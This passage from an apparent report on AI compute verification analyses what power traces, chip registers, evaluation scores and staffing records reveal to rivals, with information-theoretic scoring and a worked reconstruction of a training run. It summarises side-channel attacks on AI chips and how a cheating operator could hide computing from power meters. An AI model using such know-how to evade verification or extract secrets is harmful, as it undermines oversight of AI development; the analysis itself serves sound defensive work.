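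The targets were transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which pick out the parts of the text that matter for interpreting each token. The researchers built nine transformers with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 attention heads. They took 100 recordings of each, trained a program on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The program always got the number of heads right. It then chose the right number of layers every time for models with 8 or 32 heads and 96.25 per cent of the time for models with 16.

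Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested eight public language models, the largest with about three billion parameters. The program identified a model's family 89 per cent of the time on average, and did about as well when another job was running on the same chip. After they reported the problem to Nvidia, the company said that users with sensitive work should turn these readings off.

*Energon* tested whether a program could use power recordings to identify which of nine known models was running. It does not prove that a power meter reveals a model's architecture, though an operator might cite it as proof. The program had been trained on recordings of all nine models and could only answer with one of them, so a correct answer supplied log₂(9) = 3.2 bits. The options were also far apart. For example, the models with 16 heads had 12, 24, 32 or 48 layers. Given a recording of a model with 40 layers,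 the program would still have picked one of those four, and nothing in its answer would have indicated that the model was new.

Finding an unknown design is much harder than choosing among a few known candidates, because many more wrong designs could fit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a wrong design matches a power trace one time in a thousand. With nine candidates, eight are wrong, and the chance that any of them matches is under 1 per cent. But if a frontier model could have any of 100 numbers of layers, 50 hidden dimensions and 50 arrangements of experts, there are 250,000 possible designs, and about 250 wrong ones would match as well as the right one.

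A rival would also have trouble getting recordings to compare. It can't run a model it doesn't have, so it would need to build frontier-sized models of its own and run them on thousands of chips. Batch size, chip type and software would all change the trace. *Energon* kept such differences small, even letting the chip cool to 28°C before each recording. *Energon* also didn't recover the hidden dimension, and without that it is hard to estimate the parameter count from the number of layers.

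Sometimes, though, the rival only has to choose from a limited set of designs. An operator that serves an open-weight model is running one of the public designs, and the rival can record each of them on its own chips. A company's next model may also resemble its last. Before accepting *Energon* as evidence, an assessor should therefore ask how many designs the rival has to choose between and whether it could obtain recordings of them.

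The weights are even harder to recover. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) surveys attacks on many kinds of device that have used power readings to recover a model's architecture or inputs. Recovering weights takes much closer access. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes doing so for a two-layer image network on a small Nvidia board, using an electromagnetic probe held right next to the exposed chip. The probe took 20 billion readings a second, ten billion times as many as a facility meter that takes two. The paper also reports picking up signals related to a language model from a gaming card a metre away, behind glass, but describes that part of the work as exploratory.

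### Chip shipments and locations

Shipment records list how many chips of each model went where and when, often with serial numbers. The counts are exact, so they reveal the chip stock directly. They also set an upper limit on how much computing the chips could do. If 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second ran at peak speed for a year, they would perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the compute of the training run in the opening example, and the records don't show whether the chips ran at all, so a reader can infer little about any particular model from this limit.

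Location records are coarser. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location-checking tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that checks based on the delay in a chip's replies are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles and can include many data centres. The check also can't show who is using the chip.

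Serial numbers can reveal something that neither side meant to disclose. During the Second World War, Allied analysts used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate how many tanks Germany was making. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published the results in 1947 in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, which compared the estimates with conventional intelligence reports from the time and with German records found after the war.

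| Month | Monthly output, conventional intelligence | Monthly output, serial numbers | Monthly output, German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The textbook version of the calculation assumes that a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the analyst sees a random few of them. If the analyst sees *k* numbers and the largest is *m*, the best estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. The gaps between the observed numbers show how far the true total probably lies above the largest one. If the analyst sees four tanks and the largest number is 60, the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74. The typical error is about 1/*k* of the total, so 20 serial numbers give an error of around 5 per cent, however many tanks the factory made.

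A register of AI chips records serial numbers by design. If a chipmaker numbered its products in order, a verifier could use the serial numbers of 20 random chips to estimate the company's total output, including chips at sites outside the agreement. This would matter most for Chinese chipmakers, whose output is harder for outsiders to learn than the size of an American data centre. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on AI chips. It fails if the maker assigns numbers at random, which an assessor can check by asking how the numbers are assigned.

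### Staffing declarations

A staffing declaration might give a total headcount each quarter, or break it down by specialism, team and start date. The total alone reveals very little. A fall in research staff could mean that AI is doing more of the research, or equally that the company ran short of money.

The breakdown is more useful, because people usually work on what they know. A well-known wartime example involves publications rather than a declaration. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western researchers in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. The historian David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb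 project, so Flyorov learned more from the silence in the journals than the Soviet state did.

He knew the field well enough to recognise the names and understand what their absence meant. A competing AI company would read a list of researchers by specialism in the same way. Suppose a company doubles its team of specialists in long-term memory for AI agents. From that, a rival might cut 32 plausible research directions down to eight, which would reveal two of the five bits needed to identify the company's direction. This is a guess, since no study seems to have tested what rivals can infer from AI staffing declarations. The declaration would not show whether the approach worked, and it would reveal almost nothing about the size of a model or the computing used to train it.

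### Evaluation scores

An evaluation record gives a model's score on a named test, usually as a percentage. Its purpose is to disclose the model's capability level, and it does so directly. The test isn't precise enough to distinguish scores one percentage point apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that the same model's score can vary by one to three points between runs, and that different testing software can shift it by more than five.

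A few of a model's test scores also reveal most of its others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 leading models on 133 tests and found that two numbers for each model account for more than 90 per cent of the variation among models on the tests they share. A model's score on a test is roughly a weighted sum of its two numbers, with different weights for each test. Given a model's results on five well-chosen tests, the method predicted its other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a harder trial, it predicted the scores of 27 newly released models with a median error of 4.83 points, using only data from before their release.

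Keeping the sixth score secret therefore protects an operator less than it seems to. A score between 0 and 100 takes about 6.7 bits. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a median absolute error of 3.93 points, only about 4.6 bits remain unknown once a rival has the first five scores. Ten scores therefore reveal about 56 bits instead of 67, and the true figure is lower because the first five scores also partly predict one another.

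The public tests mostly cover mathematics, coding, using software tools and general knowledge. It is less clear whether they predict results on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. For instance, a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at mathematics.

What a test score reveals about a model's size depends on the test. On Li's test of obscure facts, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Refusals can badly distort size estimates based on this test. The estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, which declines to answer far more often.

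Reasoning tests reveal much less about a model's size than tests of obscure facts do, because developers keep finding ways to get more reasoning out of the same number of parameters. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. A verifier that needs to know what a model can do, but not how large it is, should therefore avoid tests of obscure facts.

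Scores can also give some indication of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes earlier research in which capability, within certain families of models, rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A rival that knew the compute behind several of an operator's earlier models could use this relationship to estimate the next model's compute from its score. The estimate would be wrong if the operator had changed its training methods, and the rival couldn't tell from the score alone whether that had happened.

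### A ranking from single records

From these findings alone, an assessor might rank the records from most to least sensitive as in the table below. Chip-level readings come first mainly as a precaution, because they are so detailed and no one knows how much a rival could extract from them. An operator with an unreleased model might reasonably put evaluation scores first, because they directly show the model's capability. The chip register ranks low because outsiders can already estimate much of the chip stock, at least in the United States. It would rank higher in a country that keeps its chip production secret if the register included sequential serial numbers.

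| Rank | Record | What it shows alone | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power or current of individual chips, from 7 to 10 million readings a second | Type of work; design, if the model is one of a few known ones | Size and design of an unknown model; weights | Experiments on single chips with small models |
| 2 | Evaluation scores | Capability level; parameter count to within about a factor of three, if the test covers obscure facts | Training methods; data mixture | Experiments on many public models |
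| 3 | Power of a whole site, at least two readings a second | Whether and when large-scale training took place; step time | Parameter count; training compute | Simulation |
| 4 | Staff by specialism | Clues to research direction | Whether the research succeeded; everything about particular models | Historical analogy only |
| 5 | Chip register with locations | Chip stock; a ceiling on computing | Whether the chips ran, and what for | Arithmetic, and the wartime tank estimates |
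| 6 | Power of a whole site, one reading a minute or slower | Energy use; busy and quiet periods | Step time; type of work | Arithmetic, and the simulation's results for slow meters |

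## Calculating what records reveal together

Ranking records by their individual sensitivity can badly overstate or understate what they add to a package. The most sensitive record may add nothing to what the others reveal, and two of the least sensitive may together reveal the whole secret. Adding up the individual exposures is safe only under a condition that verification records usually don't meet, so an assessor has to calculate joint exposure directly, using a little information theory.

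### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a record reduces uncertainty about a secret. Suppose a model's size is one of 64 equally likely values, so the uncertainty is 6 bits. A record that always narrows the choice to eight sizes leaves 3 bits, so it reveals 3. In symbols, if H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret S, and H(S | R) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has read the record R, then

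I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

If some values are more likely than others, each value with probability *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*) bits to H. A yes-or-no fact that is 70 per cent likely to be true therefore has 0.88 bits of uncertainty instead of 1.

An average can hide a rare but serious leak. A record that reveals a 6-bit secret one time in a hundred, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks only 0.06 bits on average. An operator that could not withstand even one such leak should also check the worst case.

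For two records, the chain rule is

I(S; R₁, R₂) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁)

The last term is what record R₂ adds for someone who already has R₁. It can be smaller than what R₂ reveals alone (overlap) or larger (synergy). A second copy of a customs file, for example, overlaps completely with the first and adds nothing. Background knowledge works like a record the rival already holds.

### A masked secret

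Let the secret S be a single bit, such as whether a company has started training its next model, with both answers equally likely. Let K be the result of a fair coin toss. Record A is K. Record B is S xor K, which is 1 if S and K differ and 0 if they match. Record C is a copy of S that is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Record A is only a coin toss, so it reveals nothing about S. Record B reveals nothing either, because the coin makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is. Record C reveals 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits about S. But anyone who has both A and B can use A to undo the coin toss's effect on B and work out S.

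| Records | Bits revealed about S |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.12 |
| A and C | 0.12 |
| B and C | 0.12 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

A negotiator who relied on a sensitivity ranking would try to keep C out of the package and freely offer A and B. But A and B together would reveal the whole secret, even with C withheld.

Cryptographers mask secrets this way deliberately, but in verification the masking happens by accident when an unknown quantity such as utilisation obscures the link between a record and a secret. If a spy has already told the rival the value of K, the rival can work out the secret from record B alone.

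Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, ranked sets of measurements by how often the best possible guess based on each set would be wrong. Adding a measurement to a set can never make the best guess worse, but they proved that any ordering consistent with this rule can occur, even when all the measurements follow bell curves. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, proved the same for records that take a limited number of values. To be certain of finding the most revealing set of five records, an assessor would therefore have to check every set of five.

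These theorems show that the awkward ordering is possible. Their proofs use probabilities chosen to produce it, so they don't show how often real records behave that way. Still, the theorems mean that nobody can defend a ranking of single records on mathematical grounds alone.

### When adding up is safe

Joint exposure cannot exceed the sum of the single exposures if the records are independent given the secret. Independence here means that someone who already knew the secret would learn nothing about one record by reading the others.

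The proof takes three lines. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it also equals the drop in uncertainty about the records when someone learns the secret:

I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ) = H(R₁, …, Rₙ) − H(R₁, …, Rₙ | S)

The joint uncertainty of several records is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties, so the first term on the right is at most H(R₁) + … + H(Rₙ). Independence given the secret makes the second term exactly H(R₁ | S) + … + H(Rₙ | S). Subtracting gives

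I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ) ≤ I(S; R₁) + … + I(S; Rₙ)

Two copies of S whose 30 per cent errors are independent satisfy the condition. Each reveals 0.119 bits, and together they reveal 0.219, a little less than the sum of 0.237. Records A and B fail it, because anyone who knows S can work out A from B. (Differential privacy, which adds fresh random noise to every release, is designed so that a similar adding-up rule holds.)

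Even under this condition, the ranking can fail. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) showed that two copies of the worse measurement can beat every other pair. As an invented example, suppose a sensor correctly answers a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time, while an interview never produces a false yes but misses a true one 45 per cent of the time. If both answers are equally likely, a rival with one sensor guesses wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a rival with one interview 22.5 per cent. Adding a second sensor leaves the error rate at 20 per cent, because the rival can only guess when the two disagree. Two interviews reduce it to about 10 per cent, while one of each gives 14.5 per cent.

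The choice of score is part of the problem. Measured in bits, the interview already scores higher than the sensor, at 0.35 to 0.28. Bits are the better unit for this purpose, though synergy can still occur when they are used.

### Why verification records break the condition

Most verification records depend on several unknowns at once, and different records depend on some of the same unknowns. For a model of a given size, a long training step suggests few chips. The power meter's readings and the chip register are therefore not independent given the model's size, so the adding-up rule fails.

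In an invented example, a rival thinks a model has 250 billion, 500 billion, one trillion or two trillion active parameters, and that its operator is training it on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 or 80,000 chips at 25 or 50 per cent utilisation. The rival considers all 32 combinations equally likely. It already knows the chip model and the number of tokens per batch. With those fixed, step time is proportional to the parameter count divided by the product of chip count and utilisation. The secret is the parameter count, which has four equally likely values, so learning it would give the rival 2 bits of information.

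| Records | Bits revealed about the parameter count |
|---|---|
| Chip register | 0 |
| Utilisation | 0 |
| Step time | 0.50 |
| Chip register and utilisation | 0 |
| Step time and utilisation | 0.66 |
| Step time and chip register | 1.25 |
| All three | 2 |

The records' individual scores add up to half a bit, a quarter of the two bits they reveal together. The register and the utilisation record each remove an unknown that had made the step time less informative, even though both seem useless to a rival on their own.

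An assessor can get a safe sum by widening the secret to include every unknown the records share. Records are much more likely to be independent given the model's size, the number of chips and the utilisation than given the size alone, because only measurement errors are left to link them. If they are independent, the sum of what they reveal about all these unknowns is a ceiling on what they reveal about the size. The ceiling can be much too high. In the masked-bit example, A and B each reveal one bit about the pair S and K, and C reveals 0.12 bits, so the ceiling is 2.12 bits for a secret that contains only one. But an operator can rely on the ceiling not to be too low, unlike the simple sum.

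### Sets of possible explanations

Calculating mutual information requires probabilities, and two governments may never agree on what probability a rival assigns to each model size. They may find it easier to agree on which sizes a record rules out. With this approach, each record leaves a set of possible explanations, and combining records leaves only the explanations that appear in every set.

The sets have to contain whole explanations, which give the values of the shared unknowns as well as the secret. Suppose that, in the case above, the rival knows utilisation is 50 per cent, and the step time implies 25 million parameters per chip. Four explanations fit, from 250 billion parameters on 10,000 chips to two trillion on 80,000. The register shows 20,000 chips, which on its own rules out none of the four sizes. Only the explanation with 500 billion parameters on 20,000 chips is in both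 sets. An assessor who compared only the sizes would miss this and conclude that all four were still possible.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computing a cheating operator could run without it showing on the power meter. They expressed the result as a fraction of the arithmetic a chip could do in the same period if it did only the declared kind of work.

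Energy is a poor count of operations because the cost of an operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number), by 1.88 with the values being multiplied, and by 4 per cent with where the chip kept the data. A cheater can run the declared work on values that need little energy, then spend the energy saved on hidden work. The most it can hide is

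hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

or whatever fits in the chip's spare time, if that is less. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity and hidden work fills the other 58 per cent. The hidden work can use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones, so the total is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the declared capacity. Extra information and restrictions then narrow the range.

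| Added at each step | Hidden computing still possible | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, with the declared number format checked | 1.16 | Measured energy costs |
| Clock speed and data location observed | No figure | Nobody can yet do this reliably |
| Declared work re-run on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 | A further record, and an assumed difference between the two sets of chips |
| Hidden work limited to two kinds of real AI workload | 0.071 | A restriction on the cheater, with measured energy costs |
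| Overhead limited to that of a chip already in use | 0.059 | A restriction on the chip's state, with measured overhead |

The first figure already includes one check besides the meter, and it is an upper limit that real cheaters may not be able to reach. When Kimpson and colleagues built a cheating schedule that drew the same energy as honest work, it hid 0.41 of the declared capacity. But the chip's clock speed hardly changed during their measurements, and a cheater who could control it might hide more than 1.16.

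Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it should have used. The figure of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation. If they differ by 0.2 picojoules, which might be realistic for chips from different makers, the figure rises to about 0.54. Re-running also depends on knowing the clock speed. Without that, the range stays near 1, so re-running would rank as almost useless if scored by itself, even though it removes most of the uncertainty when combined with a clock reading.

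The 0.34 falls to 0.071 if the verifier assumes that a cheater would do useful work. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment, at 0.51 picojoules each, only multiplied zeros, while operations from parts of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules each. Alternatively, if the verifier assumes only that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the 1.16 falls to 0.66 and the 0.34 to 0.23.

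The overhead restriction shows that the value of the same information can change depending on what is already known. Applied right after the format check, it cuts the range from 1.16 to 1.12, which is worth 0.05 bits if every value in the range is equally likely. Applied after re-running, it cuts the range from 0.34 to 0.28, which is worth 0.28 bits. Replacing the assumed range for overhead with a trustworthy reading would reduce the final 0.059 to 0.030.

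Kimpson and colleagues measured what a verifier can exclude. What a rival can learn has to be inferred from their result, and only the general pattern carries over. Their verifier assumes the declared work really ran and looks for anything extra, whereas a rival might have no declaration and want to know the total. They also assume an operator who arranges the work to fool the meter, and an honest operator would probably leave a narrower range. For a rival, the amount of computing may be the least important thing that re-running reveals, because whoever re-runs the work gets the actual numbers that went through the chip, including weights. All the measurements come from single chips, and nobody has extended the calculation to a data centre.

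### Experiments with combined signals

Computer security researchers have compared what signals reveal separately and together for more than twenty years, though almost always to attack a device. In *Multi-channel Attacks*, Agrawal, Rao and Rohatgi (2003) used a smart card's power draw and electromagnetic emissions to try to tell which of two bytes it was processing.

| Signal | Errors when the card processed one byte | Errors when it processed the other |
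|---|---|---|
| Power alone | 9.5% | 20.1% |
| Electromagnetic alone | 15.1% | 15.2% |
| Both | 2.8% | 6.6% |

A large drop in errors is compatible with overlap between the records, so it doesn't establish synergy. Using power and emissions together cut errors by about two-thirds. But if the two bytes are equally likely, the guesses from power alone carry 0.40 bits, those from emissions alone 0.39, and those from both 0.73, which is slightly less than the sum of 0.79.

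Agrawal and colleagues also worked out when two signals help each other. Let *a*² and *b*² be their signal-to-noise ratios, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. The combined ratio is

(*a* + *b*)² / 2(1 + ρ) + (*a* − *b*)² / 2(1 − ρ)

If two signals each have a signal-to-noise ratio of *a*² and their noise has a correlation of 0.9, their combined ratio is only 1.05*a*². Pairing one of them with a signal that has half its ratio and unrelated noise gives 1.5*a*². In their experiments, the researchers routinely chose a weaker signal from elsewhere in the spectrum over a strong one close to a signal they already had.

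The formula also implies that an added channel can help an attacker even when it carries no signal. If *b* is zero and the noise correlation is 0.9, the combined ratio rises to 5.3*a*², because the added channel reveals noise that the attacker can subtract from the first. The coin toss in the masked secret example plays the same role, and physical sensors could easily produce this effect. For example, a record of a site's cooling load might reveal nothing about training by itself but still make the power reading much clearer.

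In other experiments, different records mostly revealed the same information. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes identifying the topic of encrypted chatbot conversations from the size and timing of data packets. Size alone was usually enough across the 28 models tested. For one small OpenAI model, size gave a score of 91 per cent and timing 84 per cent, where 100 is perfect. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) describes using an AI agent to find system readings that reveal which of 100 apps is open on an iPhone. The newly found readings identified the app 95.0 per cent of the time, and adding the readings already known raised this to 98.1 per cent.

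The iPhone agent kept a new reading only if it did at least twice as well as chance on its own. This rule saves a lot of testing, but it would discard records A and B before anyone could try them together. A treaty body that cleared measures one by one would likewise fail to check what they reveal in combination.

Experiments on AI chips give some hints of synergy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard chip readings, including power, temperature and memory use, to recognise training. A program that could use combinations of readings was right 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.8 per cent for one that could only add up weighted evidence. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between readings. However, the more flexible program can also make better use of each reading separately, so the gap isn't a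 clean measure of synergy.

Their comparison of two power readings is easier to interpret. On a desktop computer, they recorded the graphics chip's power reading and the draw at the wall socket. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for four methods of disguising training that kept the main processor busy. The chip reading excludes the main processor's extra work and the wall reading mixes it with the graphics chip's changing draw, but subtracting the chip reading from the wall reading reveals it.

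The number of records is a poor guide to joint exposure. Gargiulo and Kulp's single current probe was right 97 per cent of the time, close to the result from nine slow readings, although the two tests differed. A safe result for one record is also weak evidence that others from the same machine are safe. In *TRANSCOPE*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran language models on text that did or did not resemble the models' training data. Running time differed by less than 1.2 per cent between the two kinds of text, but 15 processor counters and a power reading together distinguished them with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. More than 27 counters differed measurably by themselves, so this accuracy needn't be due to synergy. However, the attack requires a copy of the model on the rival's own machine.

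A failed attempt to combine records is weak evidence that they are safe together. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) describes a glove that recognises its wearer from typing. The error rate was 2.28 per cent using hand movement, 4.44 per cent using finger pressure and 0.53 per cent using both. When the researchers gave both signals to a simpler program, the error rate was 4.20 per cent, worse than with movement alone, because the program relied on one signal and ignored the other. An attack experiment therefore shows the least that a rival could learn, since a better method of combining the records might reveal more.

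None of these experiments tested a verification package, but they suggest that overlap is common and that an assessor should look for synergy where one record measures something that obscures what another reveals.

### Scoring a package

Once the assessor has decided which secret to protect, which rival to consider and what that rival already knows, the next step is to list the unknowns that connect the records to the secret. The assessor gives each unknown a range of possible values and works out what every record would look like for each combination of values. A spreadsheet can handle a few unknowns, and with more, a computer can sample combinations at random. Choosing the ranges is the hard part, and the operator's engineers and outside experts should both have a say.

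The assessor then scores every record alone, every pair and every triple. A package of 20 measures has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which a computer can score quickly. A pair that scores well above the sum of its two records' scores needs attention, even if both records scored zero. Triples matter because calculating a secret can require two other unknown values, as the parameter count did in the step-time example. Larger combinations can also matter, so the assessor should score the whole package too. If that score is well above the best triple's, some larger group is responsible, and the assessor has to keep searching.

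Finally, the assessor removes one measure at a time and notes how far the whole package's score drops. This drop is the measure's added exposure, and it should replace the single score in the ranking. In the masked-bit example, A and B each have an added exposure of 0.88 bits and C has none, which reverses the original order.

Peña and Nilsson proved that removing one record at a time and checking whether the best guess gets worse identifies the smallest set of records that supports guesses as good as those from the full set. The proof assumes that no guesses tie and that every combination of record values can occur. Duplicate records violate the second assumption. If two meters measure the same cable, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an added exposure of zero, although together they may reveal a lot. The assessor should therefore also test the effect of removing overlapping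 records as a group.

The step-time example gives this ranking:

| Record | Bits revealed alone | Bits added to the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Step time | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Chip register | 0 | 1.34 |
| Utilisation | 0 | 0.75 |

Because the records depend on one another, their added exposures total more than the 2 bits in the secret, so they should not be summed. They are useful for deciding which records to remove or redesign. Dropping the step time protects the parameter count completely, while dropping the chip register leaves 0.66 bits exposed. Coarsening a record can also work, since a record with only two possible values can add at most one bit. The ranking has to be redone for each rival. If a rival already knows the number of chips from satellite photographs, the register's added exposure falls from 1.34 bits to zero, and removing it from the package protects nothing.

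## Worked example: reconstructing a training run from combined records

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that the AI company Reflection announced in October 2026 and released with its weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the chips, running time, utilisation, training tokens and parameter count. These figures make Beam a good test of what a rival could have worked out if Reflection had published none of them and a verifier had collected ordinary records instead. This example treats the number of active parameters as the secret and gives the published figure only after the rival's estimate.

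This reconstruction is an illustration made for this report, not an experiment anyone has run. No power trace of Beam's training is public, so the meter readings below are worked out backwards from the published figures. The rival's guesses are based on other companies' training runs, but knowing the answer may have made the chosen ranges more accurate than a real rival's would be. The width of the ranges matters more here than whether they contain the answer.

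### What the rival starts with

Suppose the chip register lists 96 racks of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 6,912 in all, and the site holds nothing else. A power meter shows the site running at high load, with interruptions, for 21.9 days. The rival has to guess the rest, and is 90 per cent confident in each range below.

| Quantity | Rival's range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 to 104 billion | Comparable open-weight models |
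| Chips in use | 5,875 to 6,912 | Register, with up to 15% kept as spares |
| Running time | 21.9 days | Power meter |
| Share of that time spent on useful work | 60 to 95% | Guess |
| Utilisation | 15 to 45% | Other training runs |
| Training tokens | 10 to 40 trillion | Other training runs |
| Tokens in a batch | 17 to 134 million | Other training runs |

The utilisation range has to be wide because published figures differ so much. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21 per cent and a peak of 31 per cent on up to 512 chips, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39 to 42 per cent for much smaller models. Calculating utilisation from a description of the job would be better, but Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved research problem.

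The batch range comes from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), which reports batches of 17 million tokens early in training a small model and 134 million for most of the training of the largest, Trinity Large. The models in the report were trained on 10 to 17 trillion tokens, and the rival allows that a newer model may have used more. The range for the secret runs from Trinity Large's 13 billion active parameters to Kimi K3's 104 billion.

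### Training compute

It is easiest to treat a range as a central value and a factor. For utilisation, the centre is the square root of 0.15 × 0.45, or 26 per cent, and the ends of the range are that figure divided and multiplied by 1.73. When the rival multiplies several uncertain quantities, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the combined factor *F* follows from the separate factors:

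(ln *F*)² = (ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …

The central values are 6,370 chips, 75 per cent useful time and 26 per cent utilisation. Each chip's peak speed is 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and 21.9 days is 1.89 million seconds, so

training compute = 6,370 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 1.89 × 10^6 × 0.75 × 0.26 = 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The factors are 1.08 for the chips, 1.26 for useful time and 1.73 for utilisation, which combine to 1.82. The range for training compute is therefore 2.9 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. (Multiplying the factors would give 2.4, but that assumes every guess is wrong by its full amount in the same direction.) Utilisation accounts for 84 per cent of the squared error and the chip count for only 2 per cent, so a more exact register would barely narrow the range.

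A verifier that only wanted to know whether this run had stayed below 10^25 FLOP would already have a fairly confident answer.

### Active parameters

Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives the number of active parameters. With a central guess of 20 trillion tokens, the result is 44 billion. It could be off by a factor of 2.5 either way, which gives a range of 18 to 111 billion. On its own, this range is hardly better than the one the rival started with.

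But the two ranges are separate pieces of evidence, so the rival can average them on the logarithmic scale, weighting each by 1/(ln *F*)². This gives an estimate of 41 billion, with a range of 21 to 81 billion. If sizes are counted in steps of 10 per cent, the rival has narrowed 22 possible sizes to about 14, a gain of 0.6 bits.

The published figure, 23.4 billion, falls near the bottom of the range, mainly because Beam's training used the chips less fully than the rival assumed in its central guess. Utilisation was 21 per cent in normal running. The cluster also did other work for 1.7 days, and only 77 per cent of the remaining time went on steps that Reflection kept. After each restart, the chips took about half an hour to return to 90 per cent of their normal speed. Over the whole 21.9 days, useful training used only 12.8 per cent of the chips' peak capacity.

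A rival that knew the exact number of tokens but relied on the common rule that large runs reach 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would have done worse. Its range would have been 39 to 79 billion, which excludes the right answer, and it could not have detected the error from the register or the power readings. An operator shouldn't count on rivals making this mistake, but an assessor should be suspicious of any demonstration that gets a precise answer by assuming a narrow range of utilisation.

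A rival with better background knowledge could do better without any more records. Trinity Large learned from 17 trillion tokens with 13 billion active parameters, or about 1,300 tokens per parameter. If the rival assumes that Beam used the same ratio *r*, then

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ 6*r*)

Taking the square root halves the error on a logarithmic scale. Even if the ratio could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate is 26 billion parameters, with a range of 16 to 41 billion. Beam's actual ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, but the next smaller model in the Trinity family used about 3,300, and a rival using that ratio would have estimated 16 billion. The calculations below omit this shortcut except where it changes the advice.

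### Step time

A faster meter also shows the step time. For Beam this is a calculated 2.4 seconds or so, which means the site's power should have risen and fallen 0.41 times a second. That is within the range of 0.3 to 1.7 times a second that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes searching. It is also close to a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 times a second that the paper traces to the power controller of a single A100 chip. The two would probably be easy to tell apart on a large site, because the fluctuations from thousands of independent controllers partly cancel out, while the training cycle is the same on every chip.

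The rival can also count the steps, about 473,000 in all, by following the cycle for three weeks. Some of the steps it sees are repeats, because Reflection saved its progress every 250 steps and went back to the last saved copy after a failure. The 103 recoveries added at most about 26,000 repeated steps, or 5 per cent.

Step time, chip count and utilisation together give the parameters multiplied by the tokens in a batch:

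parameters × batch = chips × peak speed × utilisation × step time ÷ 6 = 1.5 × 10^18

The published figures give 1.2 × 10^18. The rival needs the batch size to separate the two quantities. Dividing its guess of 20 trillion tokens by 473,000 steps gives 42 million tokens a batch. Its separate guess from the Trinity models centres on 47 million. Averaging the two gives a batch size of 44 million tokens, with a range of 25 to 78 million, which leads to an estimate of 34 billion active parameters. Combining that estimate with the starting range gives 35 billion, with a range of 19 to 67 billion.

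That is only slightly better than 21 to 81 billion. The calculations from total compute and from step time both depend on the same guess about utilisation, so comparing them can't show that the guess is wrong. The step time only helps the rival check its guess about tokens against its guess about batch size. In the invented example with 32 combinations, step time was far more revealing because the rival already knew the number of tokens in a batch.

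### Adding a utilisation log and a token count

Now suppose the package contains two more records. One is a log from the chips' own counters, which gives their average utilisation to within 5 per cent, without dates. The other is a declaration of the number of training tokens.

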